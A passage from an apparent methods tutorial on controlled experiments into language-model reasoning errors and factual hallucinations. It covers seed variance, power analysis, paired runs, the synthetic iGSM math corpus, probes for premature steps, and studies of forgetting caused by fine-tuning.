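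The variation has several sources, and holding one of them constant may not reduce it much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the loss (the model's average prediction error) of small models, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added, the last figure would be about 0.0105. A random choice in an edit, such as which steps get an error, adds another source. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that redrawing a random selection of training documents made scores vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.56 points, about as much as changing the training seed did.

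Variation between training runs is separate from the error that comes from using a limited number of test questions. Ye and colleagues tested each model on 4,096 problems of each type, which gives a standard error of about 0.65 points at an accuracy of 78%. More problems would reduce that error but not the variation between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which used LoRA fine-tuning, the variation between runs was about twice the error from the choice of 1,000 test questions, so an error bar that covered only the questions would have been much too narrow.

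The safest way to find the standard deviation is to train the comparison arm with several seeds and measure the outcome of interest in each run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends first averaging each run's score over its last few checkpoints, because scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next.

Synthetic tasks are also noisy. On one of Allen-Zhu's arithmetic tasks, an eight-layer model scored 55.3% and a twelve-layer model of the same width only 47.8%, even though each configuration had two seeds and four learning rates. The advantage of synthetic tasks is that the effects can be much larger, with one architecture scoring near 90% and another near 5%.

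### How many runs to train

The standard deviation σ and the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, determine how many runs each arm needs:

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ. The factor of 2 is there because both averages vary. The table gives n, rounded up, for several values of each.

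| Difference to detect | σ = 1 point | σ = 2 points | σ = 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 7 | 28 | 112 |
| 5 points | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 16 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference of 1.5 points at σ = 2 takes 28 runs per arm, or 56 in total. In Allen-Zhu's follow-up, one run of the largest model cost about $100,000, so 56 runs at that scale would cost about $5.6 million. Dai and colleagues' 67-million-parameter models took a median of 23 GPU-hours each, so 56 of them would take about 1,300 GPU-hours.

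Detecting a difference of 16 points takes very few runs. This is about the size of the largest improvement that Ye and colleagues highlight from retry data, from 78% to 94% on one set of hard problems. The table's single run is still too few, because the formula assumes that σ is known, and you can't estimate σ from one run. With three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference would have to exceed about 4.5 points to be significant, and 16 points is well above that.

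### Paired runs

Giving both arms the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. Each seed produces a pair of models, and the analysis uses the difference between their scores. If ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, the variance of that difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would reduce the 28 runs per arm to about seven. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale*, the three paired gains varied about a third as much as differences between unrelated runs would have, though three seeds allow only a rough estimate.

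Pairing works only if the two runs stay similar. Dai and colleagues started both models from the same initial weights and gave them the same sentences in the same order, except for the removed ones. Even so, their published standard deviations suggest that pairing reduced the variation for only about half of the phenomena. For sentences where "only" licenses a word such as "ever", the paired differences had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 8.1 for unrelated runs. For passives, pairing gave a higher standard deviation, 2.7 points compared with 2.1. Pairing takes almost no extra work, but an experimenter should not reduce the number of runs before a pilot has shown that pairing helps.

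With few pairs, a sign-flip test is useful because it doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed. It assumes that if the edit had no effect, each paired difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. The test computes the average difference for each combination, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as large as the observed one. If all five differences are positive, only the observed combination qualifies, so the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031.

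Dai and colleagues averaged the additional harm over all 15 phenomena for each of their five starting points. All five averages were in the same direction, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1/32, the smallest that five pairs can produce, however large the effect. A two-sided test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A researcher who has not predicted the direction therefore needs at least six pairs. With three pairs, even the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/8.

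The pairs must also be independent repetitions of whatever the researcher wants to generalise over. Dai and colleagues used the same data order for all five starting points, so their test covers chance in the initial weights but not in the order of the text. In his follow-up, Allen-Zhu trained eight pairs of models with and without Canon layers, which are small components that mix information between neighbouring tokens. The model with Canon layers did better in every pair. If the pairs were independent, this would give a p-value of 1/256, but they covered four combinations of model size and training length at two learning rates each, and all models of the same size shared a seed. The results therefore show that the gain holds across settings, but they are weaker evidence about how much it varies by chance.

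### Doses, placebos and unrelated outcomes

A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the edit may still have worked for an unintended reason. One check is to vary the number of sentences removed. When Dai and colleagues removed 20,000 helpful sentences, the additional loss on agreement between determiners and nouns ("this sketch", "these sketches") was 5.4 points, compared with 8.6 when they removed 60,000. On agreement between subjects and verbs, the additional loss was 1.9 points, compared with 3.2. They tried the smaller removal on only these two phenomena, but the larger one did more harm in both cases, as expected if those sentences matter.

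Testing several doses can also show that an effect changes direction. Ye and colleagues tested a form of retry data that is easier to produce, in which the inserted step is taken from later in the solution. Average accuracy was 91.8% without it, about 95% at retry rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and 74.6% at 0.5. A study that tested only one of these rates could have concluded either that such data helps or that it does serious damage.

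A placebo edit resembles the real one but lacks the feature that is supposed to work. Random removal is a placebo for targeted removal. For retry data, a placebo could interrupt a correct step with the same correction marker and then write the step again. If this raised accuracy as much as real errors do, something other than replacing wrong steps would have to explain the benefit, such as the repetition or the marker. The steps taken from later in the solution are an imperfect placebo because many of them are impossible to compute at that point.

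The last check is to measure an outcome that the edit should not affect. In Dai and colleagues' models, removing the sentences that helped with one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but removing those for another phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3, so the edit had not simply made the models worse at grammar. The unrelated outcome needs to be chosen carefully. Agreement between determiners and nouns is almost the same skill with or without an adjective in between, and removing the evidence for either version lowered accuracy on the other by more than 8 points. In the dozens experiment, accuracy on sums about pairs or scores (groups of twenty) might fall too, so it would be better to test a skill that needs no counting in groups, as long as the model's accuracy on it is neither perfect nor at chance.

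## Building a synthetic corpus in which every error is known

Dai and colleagues had to estimate the effect of each Wikipedia sentence to find the ones from which a model learned a grammatical pattern. An experimenter who generates the corpus with a program can avoid such estimates, because the program can record the content of every sentence and whether it is true. Some researchers do this by generating factual text from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). With arithmetic problems, a program can also check each step of the solution.

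The main example is iGSM. Ye and colleagues designed it to resemble GSM8K, a widely used collection of about 8,500 school word problems.

### From a graph to a solved problem

The problems in iGSM are about things that contain other things, such as schools that contain classrooms and classrooms that contain backpacks. These things come from four hierarchies, each with four levels and about 100 items per level. For each problem, the generator picks two to four neighbouring levels, takes two to four items from each and decides which items contain which. The problem states a quantity for each of these pairs, such as the number of school daypacks in each film studio. It doesn't state totals, such as the number of backpacks of any kind in each film studio, because they follow from the hierarchy.

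The generator then draws a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to every quantity computed from it. It starts with the quantity the question will ask for and works backwards, adding one quantity at a time with arrows that make each one necessary for the answer. It then adds inputs until the solution takes exactly the intended number of operations, and starts again if it can't reach that number. Finally, it adds some quantities that the answer does not require.

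Here is a small problem that follows these rules. Its graph has four necessary quantities, each with a random letter:

- k, the messenger backpacks in each film studio, is 9
- T, the school daypacks in each film studio, is 3 × k
- e, all the backpacks in each film studio, is k + T
- R, the messenger backpacks in each dance studio, is 15 + e

There is also an unnecessary quantity, the number of school daypacks in each dance studio, which is 6. The generator writes a sentence from a fixed template for every quantity except the total, shuffles the sentences and adds the question:

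> The number of each Dance Studio's Messenger Backpack equals 15 more than each Film Studio's Backpack. The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 6. The number of each Film Studio's School Daypack equals 3 times as much as each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack. The number of each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack equals 9. How many Messenger Backpack does Dance Studio have?

The solution computes only the necessary quantities, in an order in which the inputs of each one are ready. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so 3 × 9 = 27 becomes 4:

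> Define Film Studio's Messenger Backpack as k; so k = 9. Define Film Studio's School Daypack as T; so T = 3 × k = 3 × 9 = 4. Define Film Studio's Backpack as e; so e = k + T = 9 + 4 = 13. Define Dance Studio's Messenger Backpack as R; so R = 15 + e = 15 + 13 = 5. Answer: 5.

The measure of difficulty, op, is the number of operations in the solution. Assigning k its value counts as one operation, as does each addition or multiplication, so this problem has op = 4.

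### What the design rules out and what it costs

A model can fail an ordinary word problem because it is bad at multiplying large numbers. iGSM uses only 23 possible numbers, so even a small model can memorise the multiplication table, and a wrong answer probably has another cause. Ye and colleagues say their conclusions also hold with 2003 numbers instead of 23.

Because the modulus is small, wrong steps often give right values by coincidence. In the problem above, a model that multiplied k and T instead of adding them would still get 13, because 36 leaves a remainder of 13. Zero is also a common value, since any product with a zero in it is zero. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found that about 15% of the problems have the answer 0, so a model that always answers 0 is right more than three times as often as one that picks a number at random.

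Inventing the relations rules out common knowledge as an explanation for a model's errors. To solve a problem about a burning candle, a model must know that candles get shorter as they burn, but common knowledge is no help in working out how many daypacks a film studio has. The model still has to learn some facts from other problems, such as that a school daypack is a backpack, which the problem above does not state. The drawback of invented relations is that iGSM cannot explain errors like the one in Bruno's sum, which depends on knowing what a dozen is. Critics also object that the problems are unnatural.

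Finally, iGSM splits every calculation into operations on two numbers. The sum 12 + 13 + 7 becomes 13 + 7 = 20, followed by 12 + 20 = 9 (mod 23). This prevents errors caused by combining several operations in one step, and it lets a program locate the exact operation that went wrong. But people often combine or skip steps, and researchers cannot use a corpus without compound steps to test whether such steps cause errors.

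The format of the solutions may also affect which errors occur. Each step names its quantity before calculating it, an order Ye and colleagues chose because it improved accuracy. This order also commits the model to a quantity before it has done any of the calculation, which may partly explain why their models' most common mistake was starting on a quantity whose inputs were not ready.

### Difficulty and memorisation

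There are two versions of iGSM:

| | iGSM-med | iGSM-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Stated quantities per problem | up to 20 | up to 28 |
| op in training | up to 15 | up to 21 |
| op in the harder tests | 20 to 23 | 28 to 32 |
| Solution templates at the highest training op | at least 7 billion | at least 90 trillion |

The training problems are mostly easy, because the generator draws two random numbers up to the maximum and uses the smaller one as the number of operations (op). In iGSM-med, problems average about 5.5 operations, and only about one in 225 has the maximum of 15. Average accuracy over the whole training range therefore mostly reflects short problems. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model to answer without writing a solution, and it scored 87.6% over that range but only 24.7% at op = 15.

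A solution template is a solution with every number replaced by 0, the letters relabelled in order of appearance and each quantity's name replaced by its type (stated or total). Ye and colleagues estimated the number of templates from how rarely two random problems share one. Their iGSM-med models were trained on about 39 billion tokens. Covering 7 billion templates with that many tokens would leave fewer than six tokens per problem, so the models cannot have solved most problems at op = 15 by recalling a complete template.

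They could still have memorised smaller patterns, since even long solutions consist of a few kinds of step. The counts also don't rule out memorisation on the shortest problems, because problems with one operation have essentially only one template.

Problems longer than any in training are a better test. At op = 23, Ye and colleagues reported that 76.8% of solutions were fully correct. Puduppully and colleagues repeated the recipe and got 39.7%, and the share of solutions with a correct final answer differed by more than ten percentage points between two of their runs. Both groups' models solved many problems longer than any they had trained on, but how far this ability extends is uncertain.

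Ye and colleagues also tested re-asked questions, which keep the text of a problem but ask for a different quantity. If the question above asked for the school daypacks in each film studio, the solution would need only the first two steps. Re-asking can therefore change both op and the set of necessary quantities.

### Separating the story from the structure

Every iGSM problem uses the same sentence templates, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned to solve the problems or can solve them only in this wording. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025; usually written GSM-Infinite) presents a generator that varies the reasoning and the wording separately. It generates a graph, then attaches one of three stories, about animals in zoos, teachers in schools or awards at film festivals. An experimenter can train a model on one story and test it on another without changing the reasoning.

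GSM-Infinite drops the modulus and adds reverse problems, which give a total and ask for one of its parts, so solving them requires subtraction or division. At medium difficulty, 17 of 18 models did worse on reverse problems than on forward ones. The generator also adds unnecessary quantities that are computed from necessary ones, so the extra text is hard to recognise by its subject. GSM-Infinite replaces phrases like "South Zoo's Penguin" with "Penguin in South Zoo" because the possessive form can mislead models. A pretrained model's errors on iGSM may therefore come partly from the wording, though this is less likely for a model trained on iGSM from scratch.

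Zhou and colleagues scored only the final answers, which can hide many errors in the solutions. In Puduppully and colleagues' iGSM experiment, 31.6% of the correct answers at op = 23 came with an invalid solution. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore added process checking to GSM-Infinite. Their program turns the model's solution into a graph and compares its quantities, dependencies and values with those of the original graph. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the final answer match.

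Zhang and colleagues define op as the number of arrows in the graph, so their values can't be compared with those of iGSM. The problem above has four operations but seven arrows, if each constant also has an arrow.

Process checks can also miss errors. The check Puduppully and colleagues used verifies each step's inputs and arithmetic, but not whether the step uses the right operation. If a model wrote e = k − T = 9 − 4 = 5, the check would accept the step, even though it leads to a final answer of 20 instead of 5. Of the 1,735 solutions that passed the check at op = 23, there were 109 with wrong answers, so a study should require both a valid solution and a correct answer.

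The 31.6% also depends partly on the small modulus. In nearly half of those invalid solutions, the answer was right because a wrong step happened to give the right value or because a later multiplication by zero erased the mistake. Both would probably be rarer with larger numbers.

### Why a program inserts the errors

For each wrong step in retry data, the generator picks a quantity whose inputs the solution has not computed yet, names it in the usual way and writes a marker that cancels the step. In the problem above, it could begin with the number of messenger backpacks in each dance studio. Nobody has to judge whether this is an error, because the graph shows that R depends on e, and the solution has not yet computed e.

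A language model could generate more varied errors, but an experimenter could not be sure that each one was an error or that its correction was right. Ye and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-4 could reliably write real errors with correct corrections. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o sometimes labeled a wrong solution as right even when the prompt identified the line containing the mistake.

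Models soon became much better at solving such problems. In Zhou and colleagues' tests in early 2025, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had at least 50% accuracy on the hardest set until the problems reached 100 operations. But a model that solves problems well may still label errors unreliably. Even one that labelled 99% of steps correctly would mislabel 10,000 in a million. It might also make different errors in hard problems than in easy ones, or describe them differently, which would bring back the confounding that the synthetic corpus was meant to remove.

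A program can insert only the kinds of error its designer thought of. Ye and colleagues chose the kind their models made most often, but a model's own errors may still differ from the inserted ones.

A program that does not use the graph can also mislabel steps. This can happen with the form of retry data that is easier to produce, which presents a random later step as an error. In the example above, every later step would be premature. But if the problem gave T as a plain number, k and T could come in either order, and the program might label a correct step as a mistake.

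### Testing for unintended shortcuts

Generated text can contain regularities, for example in its wording, that let a model succeed without the skill under study. iGSM shuffles its sentences so that their position provides no clues, but it uses different procedures to draw the relations of necessary and unnecessary quantities. The number of quantities a sentence mentions could therefore indicate whether the answer depends on that sentence.

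To test for such cues, an experimenter can train a small classifier to predict from a single sentence alone whether the quantity in it is necessary. The classifier should do no better than always guessing the more common class. A second classifier, given a solution step without the problem, should be unable to tell inserted errors from correct steps. If either classifier succeeds, testing the language model on reworded problems will show whether it relies on the cue.

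Special tokens, such as the marker that cancels a wrong step, can reveal which steps are wrong. If the marker follows every inserted error and appears nowhere else, a probe trained on the activations after it can score perfectly just by recognising the marker. Researchers can test for this by probing the activations before the marker, and by giving the model the same wrong steps with the marker removed.

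Duplicates across the training and test sets are another risk, especially among short problems. Ye and colleagues compute a hash, a number derived from the text, for each solution template and divide it by 23. Templates with a remainder below 17 go into training and the rest into testing, so no template appears in both. But two problems with the same graph can have different templates if their solutions list the steps in different orders. An experimenter can find these duplicates by putting the steps of every solution into a standard order before computing the hash.

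The choice of question can also create a shortcut. Ye and colleagues found that their models almost never computed unnecessary quantities, and took this as a sign that the models plan their solutions. Puduppully and colleagues point out that iGSM always asks for the quantity at the end of the chain, so a model could avoid unnecessary quantities by working towards the end, whatever the question was. At op = 20, half of the problems stated no unnecessary quantities.

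Puduppully and colleagues tested this by re-asking questions and by generating problems with more unnecessary text. The table gives the share of correctly answered op = 20 problems in which the model computed something unnecessary.

| | Original question | Re-asked question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard problems | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Problems with more unnecessary text | 1.3% | 9.6% |

Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities lay on the path to the original question, compared with only 18% to 28% of all the unnecessary quantities available. The models had therefore partly learned to work towards the end of the chain. But they usually followed the question, since more than 90% of the correct solutions contained nothing unnecessary.

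A last test is to damage the training solutions. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on problems paired with solutions to other problems. It still answered 81.7% of problems in the training range correctly, but only 17.4% at op = 23, about the same as always answering 0. For another model, they scrambled the beginning of each solution, about 21% of its tokens. None of its solutions passed the checker, yet it answered 60.1% of problems correctly at op = 23, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on intact solutions. A study of inserted errors should include an arm with damaged solutions. Otherwise, a finding that the errors do little harm could mean that the model did not need those steps to be right.

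## Testing where errors arise

The models that Ye and colleagues trained only on correct iGSM solutions most often went wrong by starting to define a quantity before calculating the values it depends on. In the film studio problem above, a model would make this mistake if it wrote "Define Dance Studio's Messenger Backpack as" before working out how many backpacks each film studio has. It could not erase the name, so it would have to continue a step that has no valid calculation.

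No training solution contains such a step, so the models cannot have copied it. The corpus could still be the cause, because even correct solutions can leave a model badly prepared for some problems.

### Explanations other than copying

Most of the mistakes occurred on problems longer than any in training. On iGSM-med, Ye and colleagues' model solved 99.1% of new problems with 15 operations, the most in its training data, but only 77.7% of those with 23. The additional chances for error in a longer solution explain little of this drop. A score of 99.1% over 15 operations implies that each operation fails about 0.06% of the time, and at that rate the model would solve 98.6% of the 23-operation problems. Its failure rate on those problems was about 1.1% per operation, 18 times as high.

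Training on longer problems seems to prevent most of these errors. On problems with 21 operations, the iGSM-med model scored 88.4%, while a model trained on iGSM-hard, which includes problems of that length, scored 99.4%. But iGSM-hard problems can also state more quantities, and the iGSM-hard model was trained on a third more tokens, so longer problems may not account for the whole improvement. An experiment that varied only the maximum number of operations would better isolate the effect of problem length.

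Errors also depend on the model's architecture. Ye and colleagues trained models of different depths and sizes on the same corpus. On iGSM-hard problems with 32 operations, a four-layer model solved 27.3%, while a sixteen-layer model about half its size solved 88.5%. A lack of long training problems may therefore cause many errors in one architecture and few in another. Unlucky sampling explains fewer of the errors. Beam search, which follows several candidate solutions at once and favours the most probable, barely improved accuracy even with 32 candidates.

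Models can also learn a bad habit from correct data. Ye and colleagues report that some mistakes are predictable before the model begins its solution. They trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations at the end of the question, which quantities the answer requires. On re-asked problems made from problems with 23 operations, the probe classified 95.9% of all quantities correctly. But the models' correct solutions included 449 quantities that the answer did not require, and the probe had classified 288 of these as necessary. One possible explanation is that the models learned from iGSM's error-free solutions to work toward the end of the chain whatever the question, because iGSM's questions are always about the end. An experimenter could test this by training one arm on re-asked questions.

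### A probe for readiness

To study the more serious mistake of starting a step too early, Ye and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether a quantity was ready, meaning that the solution so far contained everything needed to compute it. They cut a solution off at the end of a sentence, appended the quantity's name and ran the text through the frozen model. A linear classifier then predicted from the last layer's activations whether the quantity was ready. The only other thing they trained was a small change to the input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), so that the model could handle the unusual format. As a control, they repeated this with a model that had random weights. The probe was less accurate on that model, so the information came mainly from pretraining rather than from training the probe.

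The probe was about 99% accurate across all quantities but less accurate on the first wrong step of a solution. On problems with 23 operations, it correctly classified 473 of 667 such steps (71%) as not ready, and on the longer iGSM-hard problems it did so for around 60%. None of the quantities in these steps was ready, so a probe that always answered "not ready" would score 100%, and these figures should not be compared with a 50% chance rate. The 60% is informative because the probe rarely answers "not ready" about a quantity that is ready.

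Suppose a model writes 1,000 steps, of which 20 are wrong. The table shows what happens if the probe flags 60% of the wrong steps and 1% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct steps | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| All steps | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |

A step that the probe flags has a 55% chance of being wrong, compared with 2% for a step picked at random, so nearly half of the flags are false alarms. The probe also misses eight of the 20 errors. Its overall accuracy of 98.2% is misleading, because a probe that never flagged anything would score 98%.

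Ye and colleagues interpret these results differently in two papers published a month apart. The earlier paper emphasises the wrong steps that the probe misses. In those steps, the activations represent the quantity as ready, so the error seems to arise before the model writes anything. The later paper emphasises the wrong steps that the probe catches, and describes the models as "regretful". It suggests that a model must assess many quantities at once before picking one, and can assess a single quantity better after naming it. Both accounts could be right about different errors. The probe cannot settle this because it always reads the activations after the quantity's name, so it doesn't show what information the model had when it chose that name.

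Being able to read a signal from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. The classifier learns from labels the experimenter supplies, and it can pick up information that has no influence on the model's next token. In a standard transformer, the last layer's output at one position affects later text only through the token chosen there, so a signal present only in that output could easily have no effect. The training data for these models also contained no solutions that cancel a step, so the models had no learned way to act on the signal. To test whether a model uses the signal, an experimenter would have to change it in the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

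### Regenerating flagged steps

Ye and colleagues instead edited the text, deleting each sentence where the probe flagged a step and having the model sample another, up to ten times per solution. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy rose from about 78% to 80%. With 4,096 test problems, chance alone could produce a difference nearly that large, but accuracy also rose by about 2 points on the longest iGSM-hard problems.

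One likely reason for the small gain is that resampling keeps the errors that the probe misses. Suppose the model picks a wrong quantity nine times out of ten at a difficult step, and the probe has the error rates in the table. Of 1,000 attempts, 900 are wrong, and the probe misses 360 of them. Of the 100 right attempts, 99 pass. The step that is kept is therefore still wrong 78% of the time (360 out of 459).

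Ye and colleagues built a perfect detector of wrong steps from the generator's record of which quantities were ready to compute, and it raised accuracy much more than the probe did. The model and the method of resampling were the same, so the probe's mistakes account for much of the difference. The result also shows, as a probe alone could not, that premature steps cause many of the wrong answers and that the model can often produce a valid step from the same point. But a separate program decided when to delete a sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that the model itself acts on the signal. It also doesn't show what in the training data made the wrong steps probable, since every version used a model trained on the same kind of data.

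### Facts that a model has not learned

The answer to an iGSM problem follows from its text, but a model can answer most factual questions only if it has learned the fact. A model that gives the wrong birth year for a singer may never have seen the right year, may have seen it without learning it, or may have learned the wrong year from a web page. If the model was trained on a web corpus, researchers usually can't tell which happened.

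Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained models from scratch on facts from Google's knowledge graph. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a title. They gave the model the subject and relation and counted any object that did not match the graph as a hallucination. They also trained detectors to recognise hallucinations, and divided the facts into three sets:

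| Set | Language model trained on it | Detector trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | Yes | Yes |
| Partly visible | Yes | No |
| Invisible | No | No |

"Partly visible" means the language model trained on the fact but the detector did not. This set is needed because a detector that has trained on a fact could reject a wrong answer from memory, without using any information about the language model's error. Hron and colleagues kept all facts about a subject in the same set, since a model could otherwise infer a fact it had not trained on from one it had, such as a person's age from their date of birth.

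If the model answers wrongly about an invisible fact, it never saw that fact in training, whereas errors on the other two sets involve facts it saw but did not learn. The design treats the graph as true, which excludes false training text. To study the effects of false text, an experimenter could add an arm in which some objects are false and count how often the model repeats them.

Larger models and models that trained for longer made fewer errors on the facts they had trained on. The largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time after its longest training on just 1% of the graph. Always choosing the most probable token reduced this to about 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the valid answers when a question had several, such as who wrote a paper. Every model was wrong at least half of the time on invisible facts, because many facts, such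 as track titles, cannot be inferred from others.

Models needed 20 or more passes over the data to get close to their lowest error rate on seen facts. Training for that long eventually increased errors on unseen facts. With model size and the number of passes held constant, a larger dataset also increased errors on seen facts, because there was more to memorise. These numbers probably don't carry over to web text, where many facts recur in different words, but they show that a model can fail to learn a true statement even after training on it many times.

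The training loss is a poor guide to such errors. In Hron and colleagues' experiments, the error rate of two mid-sized models rose late in training without a matching rise in the loss. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, a 2026 study of models trained on synthetic graphs, also found that hallucinations can appear while the loss is falling, and linked them to both underfitting and overfitting. An experimenter should therefore measure errors on seen and unseen facts separately throughout training.

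### Whether larger models' errors are harder to detect

Hron and colleagues also report that hallucinations become harder to detect as models get larger. Accuracy would be misleading here, for the same reason as in the readiness example, so they relied on the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. The area was smallest for the largest models.

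This measure depends on how many of the answers are wrong, although they state that it doesn't. A detector that flags 60% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones has a precision of 94% when a fifth of the answers are wrong, but 55% when 2% are. Larger models give fewer wrong answers, so the area would shrink even if their errors were as easy to detect as those of smaller models. The finding may still be right, but testing it requires comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate or on samples with the same share of wrong answers.

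In preliminary tests, detectors that made their prediction before the model answered were less accurate than those that made it afterwards. This fits Ye and colleagues' suggestion that an error is easier to recognise once the model has made it, although a detector that reads the answer also has more information.

### Later work on controlled facts

Several projects from 2026 use similar controls in other settings. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models of up to 13 billion parameters trained on almost 80 billion synthetic tokens, which were generated from 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The choice of articles controls which facts the models learn, so this kind of experiment is possible with models much larger than Hron and colleagues'. *LECAT* (2026) uses a much smaller model, trained on simple children's stories with added facts about invented categories, such as that "valins" are poor. The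 controlled facts therefore appear among ordinary sentences instead of as bare triples.

Researchers can also test how models handle facts they never saw in training, without training a new model, by asking existing models about things that don't exist. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) does this with invented subjects and counts any specific answer as a hallucination. The error rate is the number of specific answers divided by the total number of answers and refusals. This rate depends heavily on whether fine-tuning has taught the model to refuse, so it reflects both the model's lack of knowledge and its tendency to guess.

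### Errors caused by learning new facts

A model can also lose facts it once knew. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested whether fine-tuning on new facts causes this. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university. They continued the pretraining of a model, usually Qwen2.5-1.5B, on short biographies of 2,000 of these people. Questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 served as known facts in fine-tuning, and the other 1,000 were kept for testing. The 1,000 people left out of this pretraining provided the new facts for fine-tuning.

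In the comparison arm, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on questions about people it had already learned about. In the other arms, they replaced the questions about one attribute, such as the university subject, with questions about people unknown to the model. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the test people, whom the model had already learned about. Accuracy also fell on other attributes and on real questions from Wikidata. The test facts were the same in every arm, so neither missing knowledge nor false text can explain the loss.

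A small number of new facts did much more harm when the training data included no known facts about the same attribute. Dang and colleagues conclude that complete unfamiliarity with a type of fact matters more than the overall share of new facts. But removing the known facts also gave the model less practice with that type of question. A training run with equally few questions of that type, all about known people, would separate the two explanations. However, less practice on one attribute would not easily explain why accuracy also fell on the Wikidata questions.

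To find out how the damage spreads, they varied the wording and the meaning of reasoning tasks separately. The table shows how much accuracy the model lost on each variant after training on unknown facts in the original task. On the original task, it lost 25.6%.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| Different wording | 6.7% | 5.9% |

The side effects depended far more on wording than on meaning, so a researcher who tests only related topics could miss damage to unrelated questions that use similar words.

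Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to reduced attention to the person's name when the model produces its answer. Penalising changes in the attention layers' outputs during fine-tuning reduced the errors, which supports this explanation. However, on the Wikidata questions, accuracy improved under the penalty while attention to the names fell further, so attention to the name cannot be the whole mechanism. The order of the data also affected the errors. The model made fewer when a small set of known facts came at the end of fine-tuning than when the same training examples were all shuffled together.

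### Forgetting through interference

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, examined the same kind of forgetting with real facts. They sorted questions by whether a pretrained model answered them correctly under many different prompts, then fine-tuned it on 8,000 facts it consistently knew and 8,000 it never got right. Accuracy on other known facts rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new ones. It stayed high when they left the new facts out. They also tried training only some of the layers:

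| Layers trained | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All, without new facts | – | 95.8% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned almost none of the new facts, although all of them were in its training data, and it kept most of its old knowledge. The harm therefore seems to come from learning the new facts, not from their presence in the data. This is compatible with Dang and colleagues' attention results, because training the feed-forward layers changes the activations that the attention layers receive.

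Kaplan and colleagues then compared three explanations for the forgetting. The model might run out of capacity, it might learn to answer questions whether or not it knows the answer, or the new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To test these explanations, they varied how many invented facts the model learned and what kind of names the facts contained. Learning that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece caused mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no forgetting, even with a million of them. Limited capacity or a general habit of answering should have caused forgetting with either kind of name, so interference is the best explanation of the three. But random identifiers differ from real names in both meaning and spelling, so the test does not show which kind of similarity the interference depends on.

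Interference also suggested a remedy, self-distillation, in which Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from the predictions it made early in fine-tuning. This reduced the loss of known facts to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. LoRA gave much less protection. In standard fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, where facts appear only incidentally, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it began, because most of the drop reversed a gain made earlier in the same run.

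### From the place of an error to its cause

Dang and colleagues can attribute a loss of accuracy to one type of fact in one stage of training, but knowing that new facts cause forgetting isn't enough to identify which new fact led to a particular wrong answer. Ye and colleagues can identify the first wrong step of a solution, though this doesn't show which training problems made that step likely.

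Combining the two approaches would narrow the cause further. An experimenter could train one group of models on iGSM problems with up to 15 operations and another on problems with up to 23, using the same number of tokens and several seeds for each group. The readiness probe could then be run on both groups at 23 operations. If the group trained on short problems made more premature steps and the probe missed a larger share of them, the lack of long problems in training would have affected how the models represent readiness. If the probe still caught most of the additional errors, the activations would contain the readiness information, and the errors would more likely come from how the models choose the next step.

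## Testing whether correction is learned from pretraining data

Ye and colleagues also pretrained models on retry data to test whether a model can learn to act on the signal that a step came too early. These models became much more accurate, but it is less clear whether self-correction caused the improvement.

### Solutions with cancelled steps

In retry data, the special token [BACK] cancels each inserted wrong step. At a retry rate of 0.5, the film studio problem above could have this solution:

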